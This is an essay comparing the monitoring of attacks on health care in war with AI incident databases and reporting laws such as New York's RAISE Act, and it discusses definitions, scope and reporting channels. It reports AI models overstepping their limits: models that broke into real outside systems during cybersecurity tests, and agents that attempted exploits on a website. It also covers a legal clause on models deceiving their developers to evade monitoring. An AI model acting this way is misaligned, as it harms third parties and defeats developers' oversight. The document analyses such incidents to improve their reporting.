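# Lessons from monitoring attacks on health care for AI incident reporting

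## The monitoring systems being compared

Attacks on health care are acts of violence, threat or obstruction that interfere with health services during emergencies, most often wars. Since the 2010s, the World Health Organization (WHO) and a coalition of non-governmental organisations have each kept a running record of these attacks, which range from the bombing of a hospital to a threat against a single nurse. AI incidents are events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. Volunteers, academics and an intergovernmental body have collected reports of these incidents since 2018, and legislators in Europe and the United States have begun to require AI companies to report the most serious ones.

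The two fields have developed with almost no contact, but in both, whoever knows most about an event often has the most to lose from a public record of it. For example, an air force knows which of its aircraft flew over a hospital on a given night, and a software company holds the logs of what its chatbot wrote to a user who later died. People who monitor attacks on health care have worked around this problem for more than a decade, with uneven results, while those who want serious AI harms on record have mostly just started.

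### Attacks on health care

The law of war distinguishes people who are fighting from those who are not, and it places medical staff and their patients, including wounded soldiers, in the second group, however near the fighting they are. In *Monitoring Attacks on Health Care as a Basis to Facilitate Accountability*, Meier, Rice and Bandara (2021) trace this rule to Henry Dunant, a Swiss businessman who organised townspeople to care for the wounded after the battle of Solferino, and to the Geneva Convention that sixteen states drew up in 1864. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 state that medical units "may in no circumstances be attacked". Two protocols of 1977 extended this protection to medical transport and applied the law of war to civil wars.

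Meier and colleagues note that few people have stood trial for breaking the rules that protect health care in war, even since the creation of the International Criminal Court. Advocates instead asked global health institutions for data on attacks. In 2011 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a neutral humanitarian body that works in wars, published a study of violence against health care in sixteen countries, but nobody had a systematic count across countries. That same year, civil society organisations asked WHO to produce one.

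Norway and the United States brought a proposal to WHO's Executive Board in January 2012. Government delegates then drafted the text with the Safeguarding Health in Conflict Coalition (SHCC), an alliance of aid, medical and human rights groups formed that year. In May the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states set its policy, adopted the text as Resolution 65.20. The resolution calls on WHO's Director-General to lead in "developing methods for systematic collection and dissemination of data" on attacks in humanitarian emergencies. The mandate therefore came from governments, some of which could expect their own forces to appear in the data. WHO interprets the mandate narrowly. *Attacks on health care initiative* (2020), a WHO question-and-answer page, says the agency has neither the mandate nor the capacity to deal with the question of perpetrators.

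The system opened more than five years later. Meier and colleagues attribute the delay to resistance inside WHO, which had never had a task of this kind, and to the difficulty of designing the method. While WHO's headquarters deliberated, the aid organisations that coordinated health work in northern Syria began to collect and report their own data on attacks by the Assad government, which increased the pressure on WHO. WHO ran tests in three locations between March 2015 and March 2016, published a first report in 2016 using data collected by others, and launched the Surveillance System for Attacks on Health Care (SSA) in December 2017.

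In May 2016, the UN Security Council unanimously passed Resolution 2286, which condemned attacks on medical care. It urged states and all parties to armed conflict to act against them, including by collecting data on obstruction, threats and physical attacks, but did not say who should compile the data worldwide. For *Strengthening Data to Protect Healthcare in Conflict Zones*, Haar and Sirkin (2022) interviewed people who had been present at the drafting. They recalled that the diplomats did not set up another system partly because WHO's was already being developed. WHO's system, the SSA, is therefore commonly understood to be the UN's monitor, though its formal mandate still comes from the 2012 health resolution.

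The SSA relies on field reports from people and organisations at or near the event. Approved partners, chiefly the aid groups that WHO coordinates in each emergency, fill in a web form. The WHO country office judges how reliable the source is and assigns a certainty level. WHO then publishes a short entry with the country, date, type of attack and casualties, but withholds the town, the hospital's name and the description of what happened. By December 2023 the system had 21 reporting countries. WHO's *Stopping attacks on health care* reports 1,426 attacks in 2025, with 1,991 deaths and 1,189 injuries among health workers and patients.

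The coalition, which now has 40 member organisations, has instead relied since 2018 on Insecurity Insight as its main data partner. This Swiss-based organisation searches online news and social media for attacks, checks and categorises what it finds, and adds reports from aid agencies. The resulting SHCC dataset is more detailed than the SSA and includes the alleged perpetrator where the sources allow. Insecurity Insight's *Safeguarding Health in Conflict Coalition*, which summarises the latest annual report, puts the total for 2025 at 2,546 incidents in 33 countries. Of these, 790 damaged or destroyed hospitals, and 455 health workers died. WHO and the coalition cover different countries by different methods, so the gap between 1,426 and 2,546 does not show that either has miscounted. Their death counts also differ in scope, because WHO's includes patients.

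Three older efforts are narrower:

- The ICRC gathers reports of incidents under its Health Care in Danger programme, begun in 2011, and does not publish the data.
- Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity, documents violence against its own programmes, such as the American airstrike on its hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015.
- Physicians for Human Rights, an American NGO, has investigated particular countries since the 1980s and maintains a map of attacks on health facilities in Syria.

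A few governments also count attacks themselves. Colombia's health ministry has collected incident reports for about two decades through a body called the Misión Médica, which Haar and Sirkin describe as the country's recognised mechanism for protecting health care.

### AI incidents

No assembly of states backs the AI databases. The best known, the AI Incident Database, started in 2018 as what its director calls "a humble spreadsheet" (McGregor, 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*). The number in that talk's title is the number of reports on file in May 2026. The database opened to the public in November 2020, and a non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, runs it. Anyone may submit a report, usually a press article, and editors review the submissions and group those about the same event into one incident. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*,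 found 547 incidents there in September 2023. By March 2026 there were 1,366, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), and by mid-November the database's running numbers had reached 1828.

That growth partly reflects editorial effort. The database added 148 incident numbers between May and July 2026, and its editor explains in Atherton (2026), *AI Incident Roundup*, that many came from a deliberate search of older reports in Kosovo's local press.

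The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, uses software to do work that editors do at the AI Incident Database. It launched its monitor in 2023 as the AI Incidents Monitor and now calls it the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. According to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. An AI system then writes the summary of each case and the reasons for its label. In November 2026, OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 18,935 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times as many entries as the AI Incident Database. This comparison overstates the difference in recorded incidents, because the OECD total includes hazards, which have not yet done harm.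 One hazard from that month is a forecast by the head of Germany's employment agency that AI could cost the country 800,000 jobs over fifteen years.

The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository is smaller, and an editorial team maintains it by hand. Charlie Pownall founded it in 2019 (beSpacific, *AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies initiative*). It began as a private project on the reputational risks of AI and later became an open public resource (OECD, *AIAAIC Repository*). It had more than 1,100 entries in July 2023 and includes controversies as well as incidents.

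The AI Incident Tracker of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) takes its events from the AI Incident Database. According to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), it uses large language models to sort the database's reports under five classification schemes covering such things as the severity and cause of the harm. The tracker therefore provides no independent evidence that an event in the database happened.

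The comparison in *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) shows that all four collections depend on information that is already public. Their method is close to that of the SHCC dataset. None of them is really comparable to the SSA, which draws on partners in the field and confidential reports.

Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to report "serious incidents" to national authorities. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found in July 2025 that only the EU and China had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as large language models that serve many purposes. California and New York were then considering bills, which have since become law as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The American federal government is at an earlier stage. In May 2026, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026)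 presented working definitions and a plan for guidance on behalf of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

### Why attack monitoring is a useful comparison

People who design AI incident reporting have looked for models from the start, mostly in the same fields. Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail*, which announced the AI Incident Database, named two: the records of civil aviation, where decades of learning from incidents had cut fatalities eightyfold since 1970, and the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, which gives each publicly known software flaw a shared identifier. Wei and Heim made the broadest survey, with nine case studies: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare (meaning patient safety). Dixon and Frase, writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at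 Georgetown University, studied healthcare, transportation and cybersecurity. They warned that voluntary reporting by hospitals had left incidents out and produced data that nobody could compare, and they recommended an independent board to investigate root causes, based on the example of transportation.

Neither list includes the monitoring of violence in war, and later work has drawn mostly on similar fields. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025) uses the examples of medicine and aviation to argue for a database of AI incidents in finance. Turri (2026), in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, recommends aviation and cybersecurity as models. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) also draws on epidemiology and shipping for forecasting methods.

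These are good models, but in most of them the people who hold the information have some reason to share it. Pilots and air traffic controllers who write to the American Aviation Safety Reporting System need not fear discipline unless they were grossly negligent. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the Federal Aviation Administration's reporting systems, but nobody has much reason to hide a bird strike. Even in these industries, people have less reason to report when they might be blamed. Wei and Heim warn that a voluntary channel fails if the people who report expect a fine, and *Beyond Training* (2026) holds that without investigators separate from both operators and regulators, operators tend to suppress reports and regulators tend to politicise them.

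Monitors of attacks on health care usually work without the government's cooperation, and Haar and Sirkin describe how much that cooperation matters. In Ukraine in 2022, the health ministry wanted the attacks recorded and its hospitals documented them, so WHO could verify and publish faster than it had elsewhere. In Tigray, the region of northern Ethiopia where a civil war began in 2020, the SSA had not recorded a single attack by the time they wrote, although the murder of three MSF workers there was widely known. Insecurity Insight, working largely from open sources, had recorded 75 incidents for Ethiopia as a whole. Haar and Sirkin point out that the SSA depends on the cooperation of each WHO country office, that the host government can influence that office, and that governments tend to withhold reports when their own forces are suspected.

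AI developers fall somewhere between the airline pilot and the army. They need to catalogue failures to improve their products, but the same catalogue is evidence in a product liability suit, and McGregor thinks this makes data on accidents and malfunctions politically hard to collect. The existing databases already operate without the developers' help. Wei and Heim consider these databases' lack of support from industry and government a defect. They note that most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society, whereas eight of the nine industries they examine have reporting regimes that go beyond independent databases. They propose winning that support, which is a sensible aim. Until somebody achieves it, an AI incident database has to work from outside, as attack monitors do, and the monitors' experience of what can and cannot be learned that way seems at least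 as relevant as aviation's.

The nearest thing to such a comparison so far comes from epidemiology. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) start from the fact that health agencies have always had to act on late and incomplete counts of disease. They argue that recorded AI incidents can rise because of more harm per use, more use, or more press attention, and that a raw count does not separate these causes. They correct the counts as far as the data allow, for example by dividing self-driving car crashes by miles driven, and then ask experts to place each type of harm in one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through rapid expansion to "rare and mitigated". When they tried their statistical models without the experts, they judged the models inadequate.

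This approach is closer to attack monitoring than anything borrowed from aviation, because it treats incomplete data as normal. However, it treats incidents like cases of disease, so it does not account for people who deny responsibility or threaten those who report them. The record on attacks has most to offer on that problem. None of this earlier work draws on that record, so any lesson carried from hospitals in war to AI is an inference, and its strength depends on how alike the two fields are on the point in question.

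### Where the two fields differ

An attack on health care usually happens to identifiable people at a specific place and date, and partners who report to the SSA can enter the facility and its coordinates. Some AI incidents are similar. At 11:31 on 9 November 2026, an autonomous bus in Toyooka, Japan, swerved away from an oncoming vehicle and struck a stone wall beside a bus stop. The city published a notice, and the AI Incident Database recorded the crash as Incident 1825.

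But the same database has an entry on pricing software that allegedly helped petrol stations in California coordinate higher prices, and another on hiring tools that allegedly scored job applicants in secret. Such harm is spread thinly over many people, most of whom do not know they have anything to report. Attacks on health care differ only in degree, because WHO also counts intimidation and obstruction as attacks, and a threat made by telephone leaves no physical damage.

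Cause is a deeper difference. When a shell goes through the wall of a ward, nobody doubts what wrecked it; the argument is about who fired and whether they meant to. With AI it often runs the other way. The name of the product is in the first headline and the argument is over whether the product did the harm, as in the lawsuits and press reports about chatbots and suicide. Turri gives some of the reasons: a system's behaviour depends on the setting and the data it works with, later updates and retraining can change it, and its visible conduct reveals little about what produced it. (Fraud with cloned voices is an exception, since there the machine's part may be clear and the swindler unknown.)

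Evidence of attacks on health care is also easier for outsiders to collect. They can photograph a ruined hospital, interview the staff or buy a satellite image, and Insecurity Insight uses satellite images for Ukraine. For an AI system, the evidence consists of logs, instructions and model versions, most of which only the developer or the operator has. Even a technically expert victim may not be able to establish much without them. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI published an account of AI agents that had attempted exploits on its website during another firm's safety tests. It did not name the models or their developers because it had been unable to verify independently which ones were involved.

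Monitors of attacks on health care also have a common legal standard that AI incident monitors lack, because an attack on a hospital may breach a rule that nearly every state has accepted. The OECD monitor, for example, classes as an incident Qantas's decision to cut 850 jobs while it outsourced work and adopted AI, which may have harmed those employees but was not obviously a wrong. AI also has no single institution responsible for it, whereas health has WHO. McGregor says that AI "has no administrative boundaries" and counts about 23 bodies concerned with incident reporting and another seven concerned with AI or algorithmic incidents, as well as dozens that deal with security, data breaches and children's safety online.

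## Deciding what counts as an incident

Anyone who records incidents has to decide which events to count, and that decision limits what people can learn from the totals. Most monitors of attacks on health care accept WHO's one-sentence definition, but they still count different things because each has added its own conditions and looked for events in different places. AI incident reporting lacks even a widely accepted definition. The OECD and the state of New York define incidents so differently that an event can meet the OECD's definition and fall entirely outside New York's.

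### WHO's definition, clause by clause

WHO defines an attack on health care as an act that interferes with the "availability, access and delivery" of preventive or curative services "during emergencies". The act can be physical or verbal violence, a threat of violence, or obstruction.

The opening clause covers a very wide range of conduct, including shouting at a nurse and turning an ambulance back at a checkpoint. But someone must have done something, so a clinic that closes because its funding ran out has not suffered an attack, however bad the result for its patients.

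Under the interference clause in WHO's wording, the harm that matters is harm to a service, so an incident can count even if nobody is hurt. The Safeguarding Health in Conflict Coalition's *2025 SHCC Annual Report* (2026) describes an armed man who stormed a hospital in Yemen's Amran governorate in April 2025 and threatened the staff with a hand grenade. The aid organisation that supported the hospital suspended its work for 24 hours, and that suspension alone would qualify the case as an incident.

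The emergency clause limits the setting to emergencies, which need not be wars. In 2016 and 2017, WHO concentrated on 47 countries and territories, including Fiji and Ecuador, where it was responding to an emergency, whatever its cause.

*Methodologies for evaluating impacts of attacks on health in conflict* (Haar, Fast and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attack under WHO's definition is not necessarily unlawful. To judge whether it was, a lawyer would also need to know who did it, whether they meant to, whether they fired indiscriminately and whether the hospital had lost its legal protection, which can happen if fighters use it to harm the enemy. Those questions can take years to answer. WHO's definition does not depend on them, so a country office can record a damaged hospital in the week of the strike without deciding whether the strike was a war crime.

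Organisations that monitor attacks must also decide what "health care" includes. Haar and colleagues find general agreement on four groups (workers, patients, facilities and transport) but much less on borderline cases. Some organisations count everyone employed at a hospital as a health worker, including porters and cleaners, while others do not. They also differ on whether laboratories, medical schools and fertility clinics count as health facilities. Haar and colleagues advise organisations to state their choices openly, whatever they are.

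The SSA sorts attacks that meet the definition into 15 types. WHO's published examples include violence with heavy weapons, violence with individual weapons, sexual assault, armed searches, arson, the removal of equipment, the military use of a facility and denial of access. WHO's *Attacks on health care in the Gaza Strip* lists 216 attacks for 2025, of which 58 percent involved heavy weapons, 55 percent obstruction and 19 percent individual weapons. The percentages add up to more than 100 because an attack can have several types. For example, a strike that damages a hospital may also block the road to it. Recording several types is sensible because a monitor who could choose only one would have to leave out either the damage or the blocked road.

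However, the types can be too coarse. Chatham House, a London policy institute, gives the example of heavy weapons in Syria. The system defines these as weapons that take more than one person to use, so an air strike, a small mortar, a tank gun and a truck-mounted machine gun all get the same label. The data then don't distinguish a barrel bomb dropped on a city hospital from a mortar round that strayed from the front line, although the two suggest different culprits and call for different precautions.

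### The coalition's conditions

The SHCC dataset follows WHO's definition but leaves out the emergency clause and substitutes conflict. For this the Safeguarding Health in Conflict Coalition borrows the categories of the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish university project that classifies the world's armed conflicts. A country qualifies if it has at least one of the following:

- fighting over government or territory, with a state on at least one side and at least 25 battle deaths in a calendar year
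- fighting between organised groups, none of them a government, with the same minimum
- deliberate violence against civilians by a government or an organised group, with at least 25 deaths in a year

Gang violence in Haiti and Mexico qualifies under these rules, because Uppsala treats the gangs as organised groups.

Unlike WHO, the coalition also requires the perpetrator to belong to a party to the conflict. If a patient's brother punches a doctor in a war zone, the coalition doesn't count it, though it concedes that health workers may experience this kind of violence more often than attacks by soldiers. It excludes these cases because it wants to influence how armed forces behave, so its data cannot show how dangerous nursing is in general.

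In other respects the coalition includes more incidents than WHO's wording suggests. It counts violence by conflict parties against health workers wherever they are, even at home or out shopping. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, it recorded two doctors and a dentist killed when Israeli air strikes hit their homes in Tehran. A dentist's death at home does not obviously interfere with a health service in WHO's sense, but the coalition reasons that such deaths frighten other staff into leaving the profession or the area, so the service suffers later. In Gaza it also counts violence close to health facilities, because the strip has so few main roads that an explosion on one can stop ambulances and keep staff from work.

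The coalition has had trouble applying its condition about perpetrators because it sometimes lacks information about them. With robberies and kidnappings, it often cannot tell whether the culprits were fighters or ordinary criminals, so it judges by the likeliest motive. The problem was worse with data imported from WHO, which publishes nothing about perpetrators. According to *Unrelenting Violence*, the Safeguarding Health in Conflict Coalition's report on 2021, the coalition took 277 incidents from WHO's SSA and assumed that conflict actors were responsible for all of them. Some of those incidents may have been the work of angry relatives, and nobody using the combined dataset could have found out which.

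That report also explains that the coalition writes "incident" where WHO writes "attack" because readers tend to take "attack" to imply intent. Many of the events the coalition records come from reckless or indiscriminate fire. It codes intent when the description of an event gives some indication of it, but does not require it for inclusion. This seems right for AI as well. People disagree about whether a model can intend anything, and the maintainers of a database limited to deliberate acts would have to settle that question before recording any cases.

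### What a change of scope does to the numbers

Parada, Fast and colleagues (2023), in *Underestimating attacks*, compared WHO's and Insecurity Insight's lists of attacks from 2017, both drawn from public sources. At the time, Insecurity Insight used a looser definition than WHO's. It covered anything that "negatively affects staff, infrastructure and/or the ability to deliver health care", including continuing events such as visa restrictions or a law against foreign funding.

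To make the lists comparable, two coders removed events that did not meet WHO's definition, 16 from WHO's own list and 34 from Insecurity Insight's. Relative to the events left after the coders also restricted both lists to WHO's emergency countries, that is roughly one in eleven for WHO and more than one in five for Insecurity Insight. The removals eliminated some countries entirely, including Angola, where all five of Insecurity Insight's events were protests.

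Two later readers excluded 16 events from WHO's list because they thought the events did not fit the definition. This is a little surprising, since the people who compiled the list had the definition in front of them. A definition this broad needs worked examples and a second reader. People running an AI database that relies on volunteers or software to apply its definition should expect at least a similar rate of entries that do not fit.

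The more interesting result came after the filtering. Both lists now contained only events that met the same definition in the same set of countries, and they still looked quite different:

| What the event affected | WHO (165 events) | Insecurity Insight (122 events) |
|---|---|---|
| Only access to care or its delivery | 1.2% | 23.8% |
| Ambulances | 12.1% | 7.4% |
| Facilities | 28.5% | 20.5% |
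| Medical personnel | 54.5% | 43.4% |
| Patients | 3.6% | 4.9% |

Access events include curfews that keep patients away and the withdrawal of staff after a threat. WHO recorded two and Insecurity Insight recorded 29. WHO's definition plainly covers obstruction, so its wording cannot explain the gap. Parada and colleagues think each organisation found the kinds of events it was set up to find. Insecurity Insight's list was part of a larger project on obstacles to aid, for which its staff read humanitarian news every day. WHO relied partly on automatic alerts for English keywords and partly on other databases. The keywords included "bomb", "kidnap" and "ambushed", but no terms for blockades, curfews or patients.

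The scope of a dataset depends on both its definition and its search, so a reader who sees only the definition will misjudge what the dataset covers. Anyone who took WHO's 2017 list at face value would have concluded that armies hardly ever obstruct health care. The same could easily happen with AI. If a database defines incidents to include violations of labour rights but searches the news for "chatbot" and "self-driving", its count for labour rights will be low because of the search terms. This inference rests on one year of data from another field, but the mechanism is not specific to war. A database could guard against such misreadings by publishing its search terms next to its definition.

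### Harm to patients and slow obstruction

Patients appear in fewer than one in twenty events on either 2017 list, though the definition is meant to protect them, among others. This is partly because the keyword was missing and neither organisation was systematically looking for attacks on patients. There is also a more basic difficulty that better searching would not remove.

These databases record an incident as an event with a time and a place, and Insecurity Insight uses the two together to tell incidents apart. A shell landing on a maternity ward can be recorded this way. But if a woman gives birth at home three weeks later because she is afraid of the ward, there is no incident to record, even if she dies. The coalition records violence against patients inside health facilities when a source mentions it, but acknowledges in the report on 2021 that incident-based monitoring cannot accurately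 document the wider effect on patients.

Slow obstruction is also hard to count. A siege that keeps medicine out of a town for five months might be recorded as one incident, as 150 (one per day), or as one for every lorry that soldiers turned back. Journalists are less likely to report obstruction than violent attacks. The Safeguarding Health in Conflict Coalition warns that its dataset captures killings, kidnappings and bombings more reliably than blockades of supplies, and rarely captures threats and psychological violence.

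Better sources can fix some of this. An aid worker whose convoy was held at a checkpoint all day can report the obstruction even if no newspaper covers it. Since WHO switched from news alerts to field reports, obstruction has become one of the most frequent types in its data. CTV News' *WHO decries lack of justice over 10000 attacks on health care* quotes a WHO official who ranks it second in 2026, behind heavy weapons and ahead of psychological violence.

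Researchers have had to use other methods to study harm that unfolds later. Haar and colleagues describe studies in the Central African Republic and Syria that used incident data to identify when and where attacks happened, then compared the attacks with clinic records of how many people used health services. Fewer people came after attacks and vaccinations fell, even when the researchers allowed for the general intensity of the fighting.

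AI causes a good deal of this slow harm. A biased hiring tool, for instance, does its damage gradually rather than on a particular day. The OECD's definition includes a "circumstance" or "series of events", so such harm can be recorded, but the wording does not help anybody notice it. If the experience with health care carries over, databases will keep underrepresenting it until somebody compares them with other data, such as hiring rates before and after a company adopts a tool. Researchers might find this easier than in a war zone, since companies keep records, but they would need the companies' consent or a court order to see them.

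### How the OECD and New York define AI incidents

The OECD's May 2024 paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) draws on more than 30 existing frameworks and bases its definitions on the difference between harm that has happened and harm that might happen.

An "AI incident" is "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly causes harm. Four kinds of harm qualify: injury to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. The notes to the definition broaden these categories considerably. Health includes mental health, and harm to property includes financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation.

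The definition of a "serious AI incident" has the same structure but sets a higher threshold. It requires a death or serious harm to health, a "serious and irreversible disruption" of infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. Perset and Aranda leave each country to decide what is serious, and note that small incidents may add up to a serious one. They wrote this definition to align with the definition of "serious incident" then proposed for the European Union's AI Act, so it gives a fair idea of the level of harm its drafters had in mind.

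An "AI hazard" is an event, circumstance or series of events that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". The term covers near misses, meaning events that could have caused harm but did not, and more generally any risk that could lead to an incident.

Wei and Heim distinguish hazards from near misses more carefully than the OECD does. They define a hazard as a condition of a system, such as a flaw. When the system interacts with the outside world, the flaw becomes part of a "situation", which may lead to an event that causes harm (a harm event) or could have caused it (a near miss). They count both kinds of event as incidents. A person who wants to know how often AI systems nearly caused a disaster can find out from a database that uses these definitions, but the OECD's definitions mix near misses with warnings and forecasts about things that have not happened.

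New York's definition is far narrower. The state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applies to frontier models, which it defines by the computing power used in training (more than 10²⁶ operations), and requires their developers to report every "critical safety incident". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the current version on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The text in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

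- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their alteration or theft, if this "results in death or bodily injury"
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has become real
- loss of control of a frontier model, again if it causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it

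A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

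California's SB 53 also requires reports of critical safety incidents, and its wording is probably very close to that of New York's law. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Hochul proposed replacing New York's original bill with a nearly verbatim copy of the Californian law, and legislators then negotiated a handful of additions.

### Four break-ins during tests

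Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, disclosed four cases in which models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described the setting as a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic judged that they had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment.

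Most people would want events like these in a record of AI incidents, but a definition that requires injury, a deployed system or intent could exclude them.

The OECD's definition of an "AI incident" requires none of these. It covers development as well as use, and Perset and Aranda explicitly allow for harm before a system is in wide use. Use includes misuse, whether intentional or not. The definition does require some harm, which for a break-in is most likely to be harm to property. The case is an incident if the victim spent money on investigating and cleaning up, since that is a financial loss, but a hazard if the victim never noticed and lost nothing. The label may therefore depend on how thoroughly the victim looked, even though the model did much the same thing in both cases.

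A case of this kind would count as a "serious AI incident" only if it caused serious harm to property or to another protected interest. Entering a system is not enough by itself. Four cases in a row could arguably count as a series under the notes on accumulation, but their small losses would have to add up to a large one, and each country would set its own threshold.

The cases would almost certainly fall outside New York's definition, even if the law had been in force. Incidents before release can qualify, since the state's reporting form will include a question about whether an incident arose from a developer's internal use of a model, but the lack of injury rules these cases out. A model that breaks out of its test environment and into a stranger's computer may well count as a loss of control, but the law covers that only where somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. A cyberattack without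 human oversight is on the list of conduct that can make a risk catastrophic, but on a natural reading the harm must then reach 50 casualties or a billion dollars. Deception is the only one of the four kinds of incident that requires no actual harm. However, the model must have used deceptive techniques "to subvert" the controls on it, which comes close to requiring intent, and Anthropic found no concealment.

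| Definition | Injury required? | Deployment required? | Intent required? | The four test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, AI incident | No, other harm is enough | No | No | Included if the victim suffered a loss |
| OECD, serious AI incident | No, but the harm must be serious | No | No | Probably excluded |
| OECD, AI hazard | No | No | No | Included if no harm followed |
| New York, critical safety incident | Yes, except for very large property damage or deception | No | Only for deception | Almost certainly excluded |

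Wei and Heim's terms describe what happened better than any of these labels. The model's readiness to attack was a hazard, and the mistaken connection to the internet turned that hazard into a situation. Each break-in was then a near miss or a harm event, depending on the damage. A record that kept these stages separate would be somewhat useful to the next company planning such a test.

WHO's list of types of attack on health care includes the armed or violent search of a health facility. If soldiers force their way into a hospital, walk through the wards and leave without touching anyone, WHO can still record an attack, because the entry itself disrupts the hospital's work. An AI model entering a system without authorization is a similar event. Of the definitions in the table, only the OECD's definition of a hazard covers it without requiring damage.

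### Recording broadly, coding narrowly

The attack monitors have ended up, without quite planning it, including a wide range of events and sorting them under narrower labels. Insecurity Insight's *Attacks on Health Care News Brief* (2026) places events that fit the coalition's definition in a separate section. The organization's online map has a separate "political" category, which Health Policy Watch's *Attacks on Healthcare* describes as covering attacks by governments on health workers, such as those during the uprising in Iran in January 2026. Users can select only wartime attacks, or move the boundary if they think it is in the wrong place. They couldn't move it if Insecurity Insight had discarded the political cases at the start.

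An equivalent database for AI would include any event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. It would code each event by the kind and severity of the harm, whether the system was deployed or being tested, and what is known about intent. It could also code whether the event met New York's threshold. Researchers could then count the events that fell just short, which would help a legislature judge whether the threshold is in the right place.

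A wide definition can overload reviewers, as many people who run such systems would point out. Parada and colleagues found that broad search terms bring in an overwhelming amount of material, much of it irrelevant. The coalition's data partner uses software to sort incoming articles by relevance and subject, and trained staff then make every decision about inclusion. It still recorded more than 2,500 incidents for 2025, under a definition that includes verbal threats. The wide definition alone did not make the system unworkable, but an AI database could face much more material, because AI products have far more users than there are hospitals in war zones.

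A second complaint is that wide definitions blur severity, since a threat and a bombing each add one to the total. That is true, and a good reason not to rely on the total. For the war in Iran, the coalition reports 27 incidents, along with 19 health workers killed and 14 cases of damage to health facilities, which gives a much better idea of what happened. But separate figures depend on somebody filling in the codes. Of the 277 incidents that the coalition took from WHO for 2021, 21 had information in only one or two of the three main fields, and the coalition usually could not work out what had happened. The problem there was the coding, not the wide definition, and the same is true of Chatham House's complaint about heavy weapons. An AI database with a small staff would therefore do better to have five codes that its editors always complete than 30 that they mostly leave blank.

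Thresholds are harder to avoid in a law than in a database. New York can fine a large developer up to a million dollars for a first failure to report, and a company facing that penalty is entitled to know exactly what it must report. Wei and Heim observe that systems for learning and systems for accountability tend to need opposite designs, and the breadth of the definition seems to be an example. But it matters what a threshold applies to. The coalition's minimum of 25 deaths a year applies to the conflict as a whole. Once a country has passed it, a threat against one nurse goes into the dataset. New York also has a general threshold, the computing power that makes a model a frontier model, but it adds a second threshold for each event. Small events that might have warned of a large one therefore never reach the state, even when they involve the most powerful models. A legislator who wanted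 to limit the burden on companies could keep the threshold for models and relax the one for events, at least for cases like the four break-ins.

The monitors' experience gives less support to the OECD's idea of a hazard. WHO's definition sets a low bar for severity, but it requires that somebody did something and that a service suffered. Even a threat is an act that happened on a particular date. The OECD's phrase "could plausibly lead to" an incident doesn't require such an act, so it lets in forecasts and general warnings, which have no natural limit. If reviewers are overwhelmed, these will probably be the reason. Near misses are worth keeping, because something happened and an investigator can find out what. Predictions could go in a separate collection or be left to the newspapers.

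## Who reports and through which channels

A monitor can record only the events that somebody reports or that its own staff find. WHO's field reports and the coalition's searches of public material each miss particular kinds of event, and these gaps have become fairly predictable. New laws in Europe and the United States require the party that may be responsible for an AI incident to report it, which gives AI incident monitoring a channel that attack monitors have never had.

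### How a report reaches WHO

Suppose gunmen loot a clinic's pharmacy in a country where the SSA operates. According to Chatham House, a report can start with WHO staff, medical organisations, eyewitnesses or a press article. Haar and Sirkin say reports usually start with a health ministry or a member of the health cluster (the aid groups that WHO coordinates). The organisation that supports the clinic sends the WHO country office a standard form covering what happened, who was hurt and how far the clinic can still function. Country offices also take reports by email, text message and a dedicated app. An information officer looks for other evidence before the office publishes anything.

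This route captures events that never become public. Aid agencies often ask journalists not to report a kidnapping, because publicity could endanger the hostages, and hospitals may prefer to raise an armed entry privately with the people responsible. Insecurity Insight's *Care in the Crosshairs*, which explains the methods behind the coalition's figures for 2025, acknowledges that WHO probably has better information about kidnappings and arrests for this reason.

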